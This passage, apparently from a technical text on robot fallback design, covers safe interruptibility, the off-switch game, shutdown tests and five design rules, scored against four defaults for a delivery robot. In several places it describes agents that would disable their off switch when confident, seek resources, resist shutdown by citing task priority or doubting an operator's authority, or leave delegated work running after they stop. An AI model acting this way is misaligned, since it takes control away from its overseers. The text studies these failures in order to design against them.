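Langlois and Everitt point out that agents that ignore overrides also fail to learn to avoid damaging themselves. A robot that ignores every timeout might likewise never learn that its planner is often late in the busy square. The designer could let the robot learn from timeouts but not from an operator's stops, and keep the deadline and its timer where the robot's actions can't change them. The training log then has to record why each fallback began.

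The log must also record the action that was carried out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that when a safety system replaces an action, the agent should learn from the replacement. The experiments in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead carry out the fallback but store the action the agent proposed. The agent can then attribute the fallback's penalty to its own proposed action, and even a Q-learning agent may learn to avoid the fallback.

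Deleting the runs that timed out doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the runs through the square time out and earn nothing, and the rest earn 10 points. The square is worth 5 points on average, less than a quiet street worth 7. Without the runs that timed out, the square appears to be worth 10, so the robot goes there and times out more often. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes a similar case, in which deleting interrupted episodes makes the agent choose the route with more interruptions.

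Deadlines are predictable, unlike an operator's stops. The delivery robot has one every 0.5 s, and it should have a fallback ready each time without trying to postpone the deadline. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the problem of scheduled interruptions, which they say may require a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch the robot off. It tries to maximise the action's value to that person but is uncertain what that value is. Switching off has a value of 0.

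Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, because the person allows the action only when it is good. Leaving the switch alone and waiting is therefore worth 4 points more than acting at once.

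A robot provably never gains by bypassing a person who always decides correctly. If it thinks its planned action could be good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting for the person's decision.

The main objection is that people make mistakes and robots can be overconfident. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e points, so the robot acts at once if e is above 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 points and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it acts at once if e is above 5%. With these payoffs, the robot defers only if it expects the person to be wrong less often than its own action would be. A robot that is confident but mistaken may therefore disable the switch when someone needs to use it.

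*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would make it less useful. They also acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

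Deferring to a person who tries to switch the machine off can also be wrong. In one published example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. The designer therefore has to decide who can stop the machine.

A fallback has no time to work out whether deferring is worthwhile, so its off switch should work regardless of the robot's estimate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes a suitable requirement, that an agent shut down in specified circumstances when someone requests it. This is much narrower than the original 2015 account by Nate Soares and colleagues, whose agents would also avoid deceiving their programmers and tend to repair broken safety measures. A designer can test the narrower requirement directly.

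### Five design rules

The following rules apply these ideas to a fallback:

1. It runs for a limited time.
2. It has no objective beyond reaching the safe state and staying there.
3. It uses only the energy and computing it needs to do so.
4. It doesn't obstruct human commands or the power switch.
5. The robot needs renewed permission before it resumes its job.

A time limit weakens drives such as resource-seeking because many resources become useful only later. A full battery is of little use to a controller that will run for 25 seconds. The limit has to be long enough for the slowest recovery, such as the 17.6 seconds that the simple controller may need to clear a crossing. A separate timer should enforce the limit, and the brakes should hold without power when time runs out. A drone can't simply stop in the air, so its limit has to include the time to land.

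The limit should also cover anything the fallback has started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing AI agents, warns that work an agent has delegated or scheduled may continue after the agent stops. If a delivery robot has asked another robot to collect its parcel, that request should expire too.

Giving the fallback a long-run objective would bring back the cached values that make the charger attractive. A written rule such as "brake, then move to the nearest clear edge" avoids this because the robot doesn't compare future rewards. If the designer has to train the fallback, each training run can end at the safe state, but the designer must then decide how to score power-off. A penalty for every second before the robot is safe could make it seek power-off, while a large penalty for power-off would teach it to resist being shut down. Safe-Sarsa updates the values as if the interruption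 had not happened, which is meant to prevent both problems.

A fallback without long-run goals can't weigh later harm, so the designer has to do that when choosing the safe state.

The robot can reserve energy for its fallback in advance. Suppose the simple controller uses 40 W for 30 s, or about 0.33 Wh, and an hour of warning lights and radio at 5 W uses another 5 Wh. If the planner always keeps 8 Wh in reserve, the robot doesn't have to look for a charger during the fallback. Similarly, the designer can reserve processor time so that the fallback doesn't have to take it from other programs.

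Obstructing a shutdown includes driving away from an operator or hiding, as well as disabling a switch. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether AI agents stop when an authorised operator tells them to. The reasons agents give for continuing include the priority of their task and doubts about the operator's authority. A delivery robot should not have to judge whether to obey a stop command. It can use a fixed check instead, such as a physical key or a digitally signed message.

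Switching the robot off must not trigger other activity either. *Safe AI Evaluation* gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. If a robot stops sending its signal, a fleet server might restart it while someone is freeing a trapped coat from its wheels.

Requiring renewed permission prevents the robot from resuming when conditions may have changed. The monitor or an operator grants this permission under the same rules used for returning control to the planner. It should cover only one trip, because permission that never expires would let the robot restart after every later failure.

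### Four defaults for the delivery robot

The table scores four defaults against the rules, with 2 for meeting a rule, 1 for partly meeting it and 0 for failing. The scores are judgements based on the assumption that the old plan is a short motion plan ending in a checked stop, and that the robot then stays put until it has permission to continue.

| Default | Limited time | No long-run objective | Energy and computing | Human control | Permission | Total |
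|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Finish the old plan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Return to the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Call for help | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Finishing the old plan loses points because its remaining steps still advance the delivery and may use more energy than braking immediately. If the old plan covered the whole route to the library, finishing it would score about as badly as returning to the charger.

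Returning to the charger can take many minutes and prepares the robot for future jobs. It is also a new trip that nobody has approved, and it may take the robot away from the person trying to stop it.

A call for help uses radio power and an operator's time, and it can go on indefinitely if nobody answers. Calling doesn't control the wheels, so the robot also needs a default for its movement while it calls. On an ordinary pavement, the robot can stop, call once and repeat the call a limited number of times.

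### Where the rules conflict with safety

The scores leave out safety. Stopping on a crossing gets 10 points, even though it may leave the robot in front of a car. The designer should first rule out defaults that are unsafe in a particular place, then use the rules to choose among the rest.

When help is slow to arrive, the robot's need for energy can conflict with a default against seeking resources. If the robot stops at dusk and has to keep its lights on for ten hours, it needs 50 Wh, far more than its reserve. It should first try to reach a place where an unlit robot would do no harm. If there is none, an operator could approve a trip to the nearest charger for 50 Wh, but not a full charge for the next day's deliveries.

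Cutting the power at once can also be dangerous. The delivery robot needs 0.4 s to brake from full speed, so its switch could apply the brakes immediately and cut the power half a second later. The circuit should set that delay so that software can't extend it. An aircraft needs much longer, because its switch has to start a landing instead of cutting the motors. The fallback still controls the aircraft during the landing, so the designer should allow no more time than the landing requires.

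Under the permission rule, a robot can block the way while it waits for an answer, as the robotaxis did in San Francisco. The designer can approve a specific movement in advance, such as driving up to 8.8 m at 0.5 m/s to clear a crossing. The robot can then reach the kerb without waiting for an operator, but it still needs permission to continue to the library.
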